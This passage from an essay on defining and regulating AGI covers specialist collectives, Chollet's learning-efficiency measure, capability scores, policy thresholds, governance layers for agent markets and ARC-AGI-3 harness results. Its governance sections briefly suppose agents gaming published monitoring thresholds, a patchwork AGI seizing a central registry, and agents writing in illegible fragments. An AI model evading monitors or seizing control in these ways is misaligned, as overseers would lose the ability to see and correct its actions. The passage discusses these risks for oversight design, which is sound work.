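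- Van Sickle and colleagues found no correlation between surgeons' years of practice, or the number of keyhole operations they had done, and their scores on a keyhole surgery simulator. Only earlier practice on that simulator predicted the scores.
- Nodine and Krupinski found that expert radiologists were no better than other people at finding the hidden figure in *Where's Waldo?* pictures.
- Chase and Simon found that chess experts lose most of their advantage in remembering positions when the pieces stand at random.
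- Marchant and colleagues found that expert accountants had more trouble than novices in applying a new tax law that replaced an old one.

Kilov also discusses Garry Kasparov, who beat an opponent 4–0 at ordinary chess but only drew 3–3 about a month later, when both could use computers to calculate tactics. Kilov infers that Kasparov's dominance rested mainly on calculation and pattern recognition, yet nobody would deny that Kasparov plays chess intelligently. Even a scientist's string of discoveries may be partly luck. If 10,000 people each toss a coin 20 times, Kilov writes, about ten will get 15 or more heads. The correct figure is about 200, which strengthens his point.

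He concludes that if people count as intelligent even though their expertise consists of brittle specialisms, a machine made of millions of brittle specialisms should count as well.

This does not follow for a fixed collection of specialists. The study shows that expertise doesn't spread to other tasks: the radiologists were no better than other people at finding Waldo. But they could still find him, because human experts have the general competence of an ordinary adult outside their speciality, which a model that only reads invoices lacks.

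The tumour experiments also support Krakauer and colleagues in one respect. People rarely noticed the analogy on their own, but a brief hint was often enough for them to apply a story about an army to a medical problem. (The experiments differed in other ways, so the 20% and the 100% are not directly comparable.) The same hint would be useless to a module that handles only armies. Krakauer and colleagues emphasise this human ability to learn from a few words, and cite research in which verbal instructions taught people within minutes what monkeys needed long training to learn.

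Most importantly, people can learn new specialisms. The accountants who struggled with the new tax law could still learn it, and a surgeon who is tired of surgery can become an accountant. Kilov says people usually have to build up knowledge of a new field before they apply ideas in it. That may be true, but a fixed collection cannot build up that knowledge.

He might answer that a collection with millions of specialists would never need another one, but it would need one for the tax law, because no specialist trained before the law existed could know what was in it. He could instead allow the collection to train new specialists, as Eric Drexler's pool of services does. The collection would then be much more like a person, but its generality would come from whatever does the training, not from the number of specialists.

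Kilov's evidence is still a good reason not to insist that intelligent skills share a unifying principle. He accepts that the inverse square law really does cover many cases with one simple rule, but such examples are rare even among experts. It would be unfair to deny that the office assistant is intelligent just because no single principle unites its skills. Its inability to learn a new skill is a much stronger reason to doubt its intelligence.

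### Learning new skills efficiently

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet defines a system's intelligence as its efficiency at learning new skills over some range of tasks. The measure accounts for what the system already knew, how much experience it had, and how much the tasks differed from that experience.

Chollet thinks that skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence because developers can produce it by building in knowledge or supplying unlimited data. An engineer builds in knowledge by, for example, writing a chatbot's answer to every possible query. With unlimited data, people could build a version of Block's machine that stores a huge number of situations from a video game, each with a good move, and treats every new situation like the most similar one in its memory. With enough examples it would play superbly, but it would be no better at anything else.

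He also explains why chess misled people. Nobody is born knowing how to play, so someone who plays well must have a general ability to learn that they could have used to learn something else. A chess program may have no such ability, because its programmers did the learning.

In Chollet's formal account, an *intelligent system* produces *skill programs*, and each skill program performs one task. When a company trains a neural network to play a game, for example, the training process belongs to the intelligent system and the finished network is the skill program. He measures how far a task goes beyond a learner's training by its generalisation difficulty:

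GD = H(*S* | *T*) / H(*S*)

Here *S* is the shortest program that does the task well enough, and *T* is the shortest program that does perfectly on the training examples. H(*S*) is the length of the shortest description of *S*, and H(*S* | *T*) is the length of the shortest description of *S* for someone who already has *T*. Suppose *S* takes 1,000 bits to describe. If *T* already does the task, someone who has *T* needs almost no extra bits, and the difficulty is close to 0. If they still need another 600 bits, the difficulty is 0.6. Of two systems that reach the same skill, the more intelligent one had less built-in knowledge, practiced less or overcame greater difficulty. There is no general method for calculating these shortest descriptions, so the formula is more useful as a guide to designing tests than as a way of scoring them.

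Chollet distinguishes situations that are new to a system from those that are also new to its developers. An invoice with an unfamiliar layout is new to the office assistant's invoice reader, but the company expected such invoices and trained the model to handle them. A request to learn an obscure card game is probably new to both the assistant and its developers. Chollet would give the assistant much more credit for learning the game, because its developers could not have solved the problem in advance.

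On his account, the assistant's 40 specialists are skill programs. Much of the intelligence that went into them belongs to the company's engineers and training software. If the specialists never change and the orchestrator only passes requests to them, the assistant has very little intelligence of its own, even if it does office work well.

The assistant could do better in two ways. The orchestrator might read the rules of the card game and play it without help from the specialists, in which case the orchestrator is the learner. Or the assistant might start training a 41st specialist without human help. The training software would then be part of the intelligent system, and Chollet would ask how efficiently that system learns. Suppose a person plays tolerably after 20 hands, while the new specialist needs two million simulated hands to play as well. A performance definition could rate them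 equally, but Chollet's measure would rate the person far higher.

Learning efficiently matters when practice is expensive or impossible, though a user who gets a decent game within a minute may not care about the two million hands. Nobody can practice a particular family's funeral over and over, and a new tax law may have to be applied correctly the first time. So although Chollet's definition concerns how a system acquires its skills, a tester can detect much of the difference from outside by choosing tasks that offer few examples.

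Chollet does not object to collectives as such. He observes that companies, markets and science as an institution fit widely accepted definitions of intelligence, and that people refuse to call them intelligent mainly because they are not human-like enough. He also treats general intelligence as a matter of degree and says that other definitions may be valid. In 2019 he thought deep learning systems could only handle new examples of familiar tasks. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 make that opinion look dated, but his definition doesn't depend on it.

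*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his proposal, questions whether efficient learning is all there is to intelligence but accepts that it is one manifestation of it. That seems a reasonable compromise. A slow learner can develop good judgment, but it would be odd to call a system generally intelligent if it could never learn anything its makers had not prepared it for.

### Ten abilities, and ways to hide a missing one

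A central concern of *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is that learning is of limited use to a system that forgets what it has learned. The paper defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To make this measurable, it uses the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed from more than a century of test results. It selects ten broad abilities, breaks each into narrower ones with sample tasks, and weights the ten equally. A score of 100% would mean AGI.

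| Ability (maximum 10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

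Hendrycks and colleagues do not seem to have published scores for any model after GPT-5. Their website still showed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026, and in November *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still used scores from their original tables. The 57% is therefore no guide to how Astra would do.

The scores of zero for long-term memory storage worried Hendrycks and colleagues most, because users might not notice the weakness. A model that rereads an entire project before every answer can appear to remember it, but rereading takes a lot of computation and fails when a task depends on weeks of accumulated experience. A search tool can also make up for a model's unreliable recall of facts, but it can't replace a memory of the model's own experiences. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and warn that they can create "a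 brittle illusion of general capability". They compare a mind to an engine, whose power is limited by its weakest parts.

The office assistant could easily create this illusion. Suppose a user tells it in March that the Lisbon supplier's quotes never include delivery, and the assistant saves a note. In June the user asks for a new cost forecast without mentioning delivery. If the assistant searches its notes for the supplier's name, it will find the remark and seem to have learned from it. But suppose the user has also corrected similar omissions for three other suppliers. A good human assistant would realise that this user always wants the full cost. The software may have saved all four corrections and still get the fifth supplier wrong, because no note mentions that supplier.

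This argument does not count against collectives in general. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that long-term memory might itself be an added module that keeps adjusting the model's weights as it gains experience, so they object only to added parts that only partly replace a missing ability. They also tested GPT-5 in its automatic mode, which used the router, so the 57% score is already that of a small collective.

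It is not always clear what counts as a workaround. Greg Brockman considers it a detail whether a model's memory is in its weights or on a scratchpad. If notes worked as well as human memory in every situation, including the one with the fifth supplier, a score of zero would be hard to justify. The fairest test is probably to correct the assistant several times over a few weeks and see whether it applies the lesson to new cases without a reminder.

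A total score can also hide a missing ability. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system could score 90% and still be severely limited by amnesia, so they recommend publishing all ten scores. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, goes further and changes the way of calculating the total. An ordinary average lets great strength in one ability compensate for having none of another. Fourati uses a family of averages:

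*M*ₚ = ((*s*₁ᵖ + *s*₂ᵖ + … + *s*ₙᵖ) / *n*)^(1/*p*)

Here *s*₁ to *s*ₙ are the scores for the separate abilities. When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average. Lower values of *p* give more influence to the weakest scores, and as *p* approaches 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together and takes the *n*th root. Fourati's final measure averages the results for all values of *p* from −1 to 1. GPT-4 drops from 27% to 7%, and GPT-5 from 58% to 24%. (Fourati's starting figure for GPT-5 is one point higher than the original total.)

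The exact figures depend on what replaces scores of zero, since a single zero would make the geometric mean zero. Fourati uses one millionth, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. Using one thousandth would give about 31%. The lower scores show that GPT-5's abilities were very uneven, but not that it was 24% of the way to general intelligence.

A score can also penalize uneven abilities too heavily. Someone deaf from birth might get no points for auditory processing and full marks for everything else. Fourati's version of the geometric mean would give that person about 25%, yet nobody would conclude that they lack general intelligence. The importance of a missing ability depends on how much else requires it. An AI office assistant with no sense of rhythm could still do almost any office job. If it couldn't learn from corrections, however, someone would have to keep checking its work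 for the same mistakes.

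## Whether policy needs the word "AGI" at all

Whether or not the office assistant is intelligent, lawmakers have to decide how to regulate it. Some people accept a principle of practical equivalence, which holds that a collective with the effects of AGI should be treated as AGI would be, because what matters is what a system can do and what it causes. Others would drop the word "AGI" and regulate particular capabilities, uses and harms. People who favor a named, defined threshold reply that a ban, treaty or contract needs a trigger that the parties agree on before anyone reaches it.

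### Equal effects, equal treatment

*Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026), written the day after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, applied practical equivalence to schools. Bauschard called Astra "proto-AGI" and didn't think the public evidence showed human-level ability across all of real life. But he argued that this may matter little for education, because a system can make the assumptions behind schooling obsolete without satisfying every philosopher's definition of AGI. He also saw no obvious reason to take away a system's tools before judging it, since people rely on notebooks, calculators and one another.

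The principle can also count against a system. Some people say current models already have the raw intelligence for AGI and lack only the right harness. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd doubts this and adds that AGI would still not exist until someone built that harness.

Practical equivalence is a reasonable standard for a school setting an exam or a firm planning its staffing. If the office assistant can write a student's essay, the teacher has the same problem whether the assistant is one model or 41 components.

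Lawmakers have a harder time, because a system's effects often don't match its capabilities. In AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan distinguish capability, the ability to solve specified tasks correctly, from power, the ability to change the environment. Suppose two firms buy the same AI office assistant. One lets it draft payments for a clerk to approve, and the other lets it send up to €100,000 without approval. The assistant is equally capable in both firms, but a misread invoice could do far more damage in the second. A much less capable program with the same access to the bank account might be even more dangerous.

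Effects also appear too late to trigger policy. Kapoor and Narayanan contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, whose builders could see at once that it worked and whose use had immediate consequences. They expect neither to be true of AGI. Its effects will depend on how firms and governments use it, so people could tell only in retrospect whether a given system had them. For example, no laboratory test could show that an AI outperforms medical researchers if society rightly refuses to let it run large experiments on patients. A regulator who wants to act earlier has to forecast effects from abilities, which reopens the dispute about which abilities matter.

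It may not be possible to apply the same rules to a single AGI system and a collective that performs like one. A duty to test AGI before release requires a developer and a release date, and an open network of agents has neither. Practical equivalence is a good reason to protect the public equally well from both kinds of system, but lawmakers would still have to work out which duties would do that.

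### Doing without the word

Kapoor and Narayanan think a company's announcement that it has built AGI should not change anyone's plans. They imagine a more competent version of o3, a model OpenAI released in 2025 that was trained to search the web and run code. Language models were mediocre at chess, but this system would play better than any human by downloading a chess engine. It could arguably meet several definitions of AGI and still fail badly at many real jobs. The imagined system is a small collective, and an employer who heard it called AGI still would not know which jobs to trust it with.

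They want policymakers to ask instead how much power people give to AI systems, and to use regulation to strengthen the business incentives for human oversight. The one possible discontinuity they allow for is AI improving AI without limit. The consequences might be sudden, so they want early warning of it. But definitions of AGI do not measure this ability, and either AGI or unlimited self-improvement could arrive without the other.

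Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, have since turned that into a research programme. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and want to measure directly how far AI can automate AI research. They give agents long, open-ended projects because most existing tests use tasks whose results are easy to check, and they see a growing gap between the two kinds of work. In their first results, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. They plan to repeat the exercise as models and harnesses improve.

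Kapoor and colleagues also call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they do not want safety to depend on aligning every model. Resilience is particularly useful against attacks by collectives, because a hospital that can restore its records after an attack is safer whether the attacker used one model or 50.

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul et al., 2025) makes a related case to scientists, describing six traps that talk of AGI makes worse. One is an illusion of consensus, in which people use the same word for different goals. Another is "generality debt", in which developers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off difficult decisions. The office assistant's maker would be doing this if it advertised help with "anything in the office" and never decided which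 tasks it had to test. The paper recommends pursuing a variety of specific goals and giving other disciplines and affected communities a larger role in choosing them.

They concede that better definitions, such as the levels Morris and colleagues proposed, might avoid some of the traps. But they think the words "intelligence" and "general" will encourage hype however carefully researchers define them. They also accept that a strong consensus on one goal may be crucial for collective action, as with climate change. An AI treaty would be collective action of this kind, so their argument about research goals does not settle whether law needs a common term.

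Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, suggests what could replace the word. Toner, in *The term AGI is almost useless*, lists more specific milestones, each with a reason to care about it:

- AI that fully automates AI research could set off an intelligence explosion.
- AI as adaptable as people could cause massive and permanent job losses.
- AI that no longer needs humans for energy or chips could dispense with them.
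- AI that is conscious, or has moral status for some other reason, would change how people ought to treat it.

A collective could pass one of these milestones and still be far from the others. A team of copies might automate AI research without being able to keep a power station running. Specific milestones still have vague boundaries. People could argue over whether AI research is "fully" automated if a human still approves the budget.

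Rules about specific capabilities can also miss what agents are able to do together. Suppose one agent looks for flaws in software, another writes programs and a third writes persuasive emails. An inspector who tests them separately may find three useful products, although together they can break into a company's network. To find the danger, the inspector would have to know which agents work together and test them as a group. A list of dangerous capabilities also leaves out any that its drafters did not foresee, which is a serious gap when the system's main feature is its breadth. Liability covers unforeseen harms too, but only after they occur. Dropping the word "AGI" therefore works best when regulators test combinations of agents and courts deal with the harms that nobody predicted.

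### A line agreed in advance

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, released its Statement on Superintelligence. The signatories want to prohibit the development of superintelligence until it has strong public support and scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and controllable. The institute soon counted almost 65,000 signatures. The statement concerns superintelligence, not AGI, but it is the best-known attempt to base policy on a named level of AI capability.

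Defenders of the prohibition explain their reasons in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026). The AI scientist Yoshua Bengio wants researchers to work out first how to design systems that are incapable of harming people. Stuart Russell, another AI researcher, sees the prohibition as a demand for adequate safety measures rather than a ban in the usual sense, since the developers themselves think the technology could cause human extinction. In the institute's poll of Americans, 64% agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable.

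This is a good answer to Kapoor and Narayanan's claim that AGI is recognisable only in retrospect. If a technology could cause irreversible harm, recognising it in retrospect may be too late to prevent that harm, so somebody has to choose a threshold beforehand, even a poor one.

The statement and its announcement define superintelligence differently. The announcement defines it as AI that can outperform all humans at "most" cognitive tasks, while the statement's definition, as quoted in *New statement calls for not building superintelligence*, requires AI to significantly outperform all humans at "essentially all" cognitive tasks. An AI that beat everybody at 70% of these tasks would meet only the first definition. Neither definition specifies whether a group of systems counts. The policy analyst Dean Ball objected that any version of the statement precise enough to enforce "would not feel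 nice to sign". In a comment published with the announcement, Jon Wolfsthal, a former US National Security Council official, refers to AGI but not superintelligence. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an early draft treaty, similarly lists both terms as names for one kind of technology.

In June 2026 the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving pointed out that a vague boundary becomes disputable only as one gets close to it, which helps to explain why so many people could sign. From 50 kilometres away everyone agrees on the direction of a city, but in the outskirts people can argue about whether a particular house belongs to it. Toner uses a similar picture, a fuzzy cloud, to argue for giving up the term "AGI". Today's systems are inside the cloud, so they satisfy some definitions and fall well short of others. She thinks "superintelligence" is still far enough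 away for the term to be useful.

The same point is a reason for caution when drafting a law. A vague word is good enough for a petition about a distant technology, but a ban has to settle borderline cases, where the word is least clear and the parties have the most to gain from interpreting it in their favour. Kapoor and Narayanan note that AI companies have enormous incentives to declare some system AGI. A ban would reverse these incentives, and a company with a collective system could easily defend itself by arguing that each of its models is limited and the rest is just software.

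OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published on 30 November 2026, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Setting such a limit requires deciding what to compare with a person, because one model could fall below the limit while 1,000 copies of it working together exceed it.

People who draft enforceable agreements tend to replace the word "AGI" with a number. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, defines superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. But they want to stop development earlier, before AGI can automate AI research. They propose prohibiting training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations (FLOP) and requiring approval and monitoring for those above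 10²². They would also restrict research on better algorithms and forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside monitored facilities. The full version of the agreement (2025) estimates that 16 such chips would need about a week to perform 10²² operations. At that rate, someone training in secret would take nearly two years to reach 10²⁴.

Inspectors can check a numerical limit more easily than a definition, but the parties still have to choose the number. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of such proposals, one author would set the threshold for an outright ban at 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, 25 times the threshold Scher and colleagues propose. Another group prefers to prohibit development that poses an "unacceptable risk", which is again a vague standard. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows how much training makes a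 model dangerous, and that better algorithms will produce more capable models with the same amount of training.

Developers could also get around a limit on training by building collectives. Scher and colleagues would let people keep using existing AI, so someone could connect many permitted models and perhaps produce abilities that the agreement was supposed to prevent, without any forbidden training run. The restrictions on research might stop this if officials counted work on better orchestrators as AI research. Otherwise, the agreement would have a trigger that the parties could accept but that a patchwork AGI would not set off.

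Careful definitions could also stop people from assuming that a system is reliable because it resembles AGI. Bauschard reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expects AGI to be consistent as well as broad. A law that reserved the term "AGI" for consistent systems could stop a company from selling an uneven collection of specialist agents as a dependable general worker. But a buyer would learn more from published error rates. An accountant, for example, needs to know how often an assistant misreads invoices, which an official AGI certificate would not show.

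### Two ways to misclassify a collective

Suppose a legislature has nevertheless adopted a definition of AGI and attached strict duties to it. An official who applies the definition to a collective can be right or wrong in two ways.

| | Official classifies it as AGI | Official does not classify it as AGI |
|---|---|---|
| **It has general ability** | The strict duties apply to a system that needs them. | *Wrong exclusion:* nobody has to test or monitor the whole. Developers learn to avoid the duties by dividing systems into parts. |
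| **It only resembles general ability** | *Wrong inclusion:* a limited product bears the cost of strict duties. Buyers may take the label as a sign of quality and stop checking its work. | Ordinary product rules apply, and buyers know that the system has gaps. |

Which mistake is worse depends on what the classification triggers. Let *p* be the probability that the collective really has general ability, *E* the cost of wrongly excluding it and *I* the cost of wrongly including it. Including it has the lower expected cost when *pE* is greater than (1 − *p*)*I*, which means when

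*p* > *I* / (*I* + *E*)

If the only duty is to report serious incidents, wrongly including a collective does little harm. If wrongly excluding it would do 99 times as much harm, the official should include it whenever *p*, the probability that it is general, is above 1%. If the consequence is a ban, wrongly including the collective destroys a useful product. If the two mistakes were equally harmful in that case, the official should include it only when *p* is above 50%. Under these assumptions, a collective with a 20% chance of being general should have to report incidents but stay on the market.

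This counts against using one word to trigger every rule, because different rules need different amounts of evidence. Someone who fears extinction will set *E* so high that even a ban makes sense at a low probability. Scher and colleagues reason similarly when they call a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable. Their opponents mostly dispute the size of the danger, which no definition of AGI could settle.

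### What rules for a collective would regulate

Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of rules for markets in which AI agents from different owners hire one another. In such a market, a factory's purchasing agent might hire a customs agent, which creates a translation agent to help it. Most of the rules would apply to agents well below AGI, so a regulator could adopt them without deciding whether the market as a whole counts as AGI.

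Market design comes first, because it determines how the agents can deal with one another. Each agent would have a cryptographic identity tied to a verified legal owner, and so would any agent it created. The factory could then trace the translation agent to a real firm. Agents would reach outside data through approved gateways, and a person would check actions such as payments before they took effect. An agent would deposit a bond before taking high-stakes work and lose it if an independent AI overseer found malice or negligence. Agents would also pay for the trouble they cause others. One that added entries to a shared database would owe a high fee if 95% of the material was already there, since clutter makes searches slower and less accurate for everyone. If transactions surged, automatic circuit breakers would slow the agents down or halt them.

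Baseline agent safety covers the conditions each agent must meet before entering the market. Each agent must withstand hostile inputs, run inside its own restricted environment, leave records that people can audit, and stop on command. Stopping is harder in a collective. If the factory shuts down its purchasing agent, the customs and translation agents may carry on with the job, so the market has to track every task that one agent passes to another.

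Monitoring would cover the network as a whole. Software would map which agents work together and look for a stable, closely connected group whose problem-solving suddenly improves, especially if it is also gathering resources. Tomašev and colleagues call such a group an "intelligence core". They would keep some warning thresholds secret, as financial auditors do, because agents might learn to stay just below a published one. Trained human overseers would have the authority to intervene, and testers would attack groups of agents as well as single ones.

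Tomašev and colleagues would recognise a patchwork AGI by its routine success, across enough cognitive domains, at tasks that none of its members could do alone. Since general ability might build up gradually, they would also watch how fast the group's abilities grow. Overseers can use this idea of AGI to know what to look for, but most of the duties do not depend on the term.

Regulation and liability would constrain the market from outside. Tomašev and colleagues take company law as their model because it can hold a firm responsible as a single legal person even when no single employee is to blame. Insurers would charge more for risky agents and refuse to cover those without proper controls. Authorities would stop any one group from accumulating too much computing power, and governments would coordinate so that no country became a safe haven for dangerous agents.

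### What the four layers take for granted

The plan works only for agents inside the market. An owner has little reason to accept fees, bonds and human checks if the same agent can work freely on the open internet. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that agents are valuable because they affect the outside world, and that every channel through which they do so is also a way for harm to escape. They also worry that careless agents will undercut safe ones, whose checks take time and money. They hope buyers will pay more for certified agents, but concede that nobody can always estimate the risks of a complex task in advance. Entry would probably have to be compulsory, at least for agents that move money or control equipment, and that would require legislation.

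Human checks are another weak point, as Tomašev and colleagues recognise. A person who spends one minute on each action can review 480 in an eight-hour day. A network that took a million consequential actions a day would need more than 2,000 reviewers, each with little time to think about any one action. Software could handle the routine cases, but the network's safety would then depend on that software.

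Tomašev and colleagues also expect the layers to protect well if their failures are largely uncorrelated. Suppose that each of the four misses 10% of dangerous events, and that the misses are independent. All four then miss the same event with a probability of

0.1⁴ = 0.0001

or one in 10,000. But suppose that in 1% of cases a common cause defeats all of them at once. The total is then slightly above one in 100, about 100 times worse. A common cause is easy to imagine if the agents, the AI overseers and the monitoring software all run on the same base model and share its blind spots. Another would be somebody seizing control of the central registry, a danger that Tomašev and colleagues discuss themselves. They even consider that the patchwork AGI might do it.

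They suggest that a collective may be easier to govern than a single AGI, because overseers can regulate visible interactions instead of an opaque mind. This depends on people being able to read the agents' messages, which may be hard if agents write in fragments, as Astra did in the account on Huxiu. Rules for a market of agents might therefore need a standard for legible messages, which would reduce speed somewhat.

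Liability is hard to assign even when every message is clear. In the earlier example of a misleading financial report, each specialist agent could show that it had done its job. A court could hold the orchestrator's owner responsible for failing to connect the results, but a network without an orchestrator has no such owner. It also lacks the registered directors and assets that company law relies on. Tomašev and colleagues accept that legislators would have to create an equivalent, and that engineers have not yet fully developed many of the other measures.

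The plan fits open networks best. A market's rules would barely apply to a team of copies inside one company or to the office assistant's specialists, because neither group trades with anyone. Tomašev and colleagues focus on unplanned networks because a developer who deliberately builds AGI from modules can add safeguards during development. The law could require that developer to test the assembled system before selling it and again after adding a 41st specialist.

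## Where the tested system begins and ends

Anyone who tests an assembled system has to decide what belongs to it. The score depends on everything that helped produce it, which can include a model, its memory, its tools, other agents and the people who set it up. Two people can therefore agree on a definition of AGI and on every test result, and still disagree about whether a product is AGI if they draw its boundary in different places.

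### One model, two scores

GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are the clearest example. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of 135 small puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that François Chollet co-founded. The foundation explains the design in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Each game is a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, and the player can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player gets no instructions and has to find out by experimenting what the keys do and how to win. Later levels combine lessons from earlier ones. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. The foundation keeps 110 of the games private so that developers cannot prepare for them.

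A system earns more for solving a level in fewer actions. If *h* is the number of actions in the human baseline and *a* is the number the system takes, then

level score = (*h* / *a*)²

A system that takes 20 actions where the baseline is 10 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. The foundation caps the scores of systems that beat the baseline and gives later levels more weight. When it released the test in March 2026, the best models scored below 1%.

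ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports tests of Astra with two harnesses. In the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness, the provider adapter, uses two features of OpenAI's interface that preserve Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condense the record of the game when it gets too long. The table shows the scores, and the costs to the nearest $100, at each setting for how much Astra reasons.

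| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

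With the adapter, the effort setting made hardly any difference. Even at the lowest setting, Astra scored 34 points higher than its best score in the standard harness, and it cost less to run.

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* concludes that an assembled system scored 99.9%, whereas "the thing on sale is a model". In *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* ("What would count as AGI really arriving?"), Wu (2026) similarly treats 62.7% as closer to the model's own ability and 99.9% as the result of an optimised whole system. Wu considers both scores genuine but not interchangeable.

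They are right that the scores are not interchangeable. Many reports had already misled people by comparing Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored on the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, as TNW noted when it corrected its own coverage. But 62.7% is also the score of an assembled system, because the model cannot play without software that sends each move to the game, returns the next picture and stores the notes. The features in the adapter are also part of what OpenAI sells, since any developer can use them.

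Which harness is better depends on the comparison. The standard one is fairer for comparing companies, because every model gets the same minimal help. The adapter seems fairer for comparing Astra with people. A person who forgot everything between moves except a few written notes might also do badly, and nobody would conclude that they lacked general intelligence. ARC Prize still believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness, but it now publishes both results.

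### Help from people who know the test

If memory belongs to the system, it is less obvious what to leave out. Before ARC-AGI-3's release, the foundation worked with researchers who built harnesses after seeing a few of the public games. A harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game. On another game, the model scored 0% with or without it. The foundation concluded that results from such harnesses mostly measure their designers' intelligence. The designers had done some of the thinking in advance, as had the programmers who wrote replies for Ned Block's machine.

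One of these early harnesses, built by the company Symbolica, was itself a collective. Its orchestrator never interacted with the game but assigned tasks to specialised sub-agents, which returned short summaries. The system solved all three public games then available, at a time when frontier models alone could do almost nothing on the full test. The team's result is impressive, but it is poor evidence of general ability because there were only three games and the builders could study them in advance.

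Chollet suggested a reasonable boundary in August 2026, after OpenAI complained about the testing of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses that are custom-made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. He accepted general settings that are available to all users and weren't developed for the test. OpenAI had reported 38.3% for Sol with such settings. Comparing that with Sol's official 7.8% exaggerates the effect of the settings, because the two scores come from different sets of games. According to Agentpedia, OpenAI got 13.3% with the standard harness on the same public games that produced the 38.3%, so the settings roughly tripled the score.

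Chollet's distinction also works well for collectives. A part belongs to the system if it would still be there for a task that nobody foresaw. An orchestrator that takes any request meets this test, and so does Astra's preserved reasoning, which is as useful for writing software as for playing games. A specialist that engineers trained on imitation ARC games might be a good component, but it would fail the test because its success would show only that the engineers had anticipated the games.

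Testers cannot always apply this distinction, because they cannot see what runs behind the interface. ARC Prize does not turn on tools such as code execution by default, but it acknowledges in its paper that a company's model could be using its own tools without testers knowing. A company could likewise put 41 models behind one interface, and a tester would score them as one.

The boundary also moves over time. The foundation notes that prompting a model to reason step by step began as an outside technique for GPT-3 and that OpenAI later built the idea into its model o1. It expects the best general ideas from today's harnesses to be built into models too. Whether a part counts as "harness" or "model" may then depend more on how a company designs its product than on any fact about intelligence.

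### What the comparison with people covers

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra took fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. On average, it took 51.7% fewer.

The human standard is higher than it sounds, because for each level the foundation took the median only of the players who finished it. Ten people tried each game, and a game could enter the test if two of them solved it completely. Agentpedia reports that OpenAI estimates the average human tester would score only 48%. So Astra was more efficient than most of the players who succeeded.

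The scoring counts only moves in the game, not reasoning or calls to tools, so a system can think for as long as its owner will pay. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game. The foundation paid its human testers roughly $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they solved. Astra looks much less efficient when the system's boundary includes the computing bill than when only moves are counted.

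The results also changed in a third harness, called PRO-LONG, which let Astra write and run code. Astra built a small set of programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote one to find a route, another to handle combat and a third to predict the patrols. ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, since its human testers could not run code. But Astra wrote the programs itself during the game, whereas the Duke team had designed its harness beforehand. Astra's programs should therefore count in its favour if the question is whether it can learn a new skill.

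ARC Prize does not regard even a perfect score as proof of AGI. It defines AGI as a system that could learn every skill people can learn, with no more experience than they need. The puzzle games cover a narrow part of that range. The same move always has the same effect, each level has a definite end, and everything happens on a small grid. A funeral for a divided family has none of these properties. The results since September are a further reason for caution, because the test can no longer distinguish the leading systems. By 20 November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. The foundation is already working out what its next test should measure.

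### Who solved the Navier–Stokes problem?

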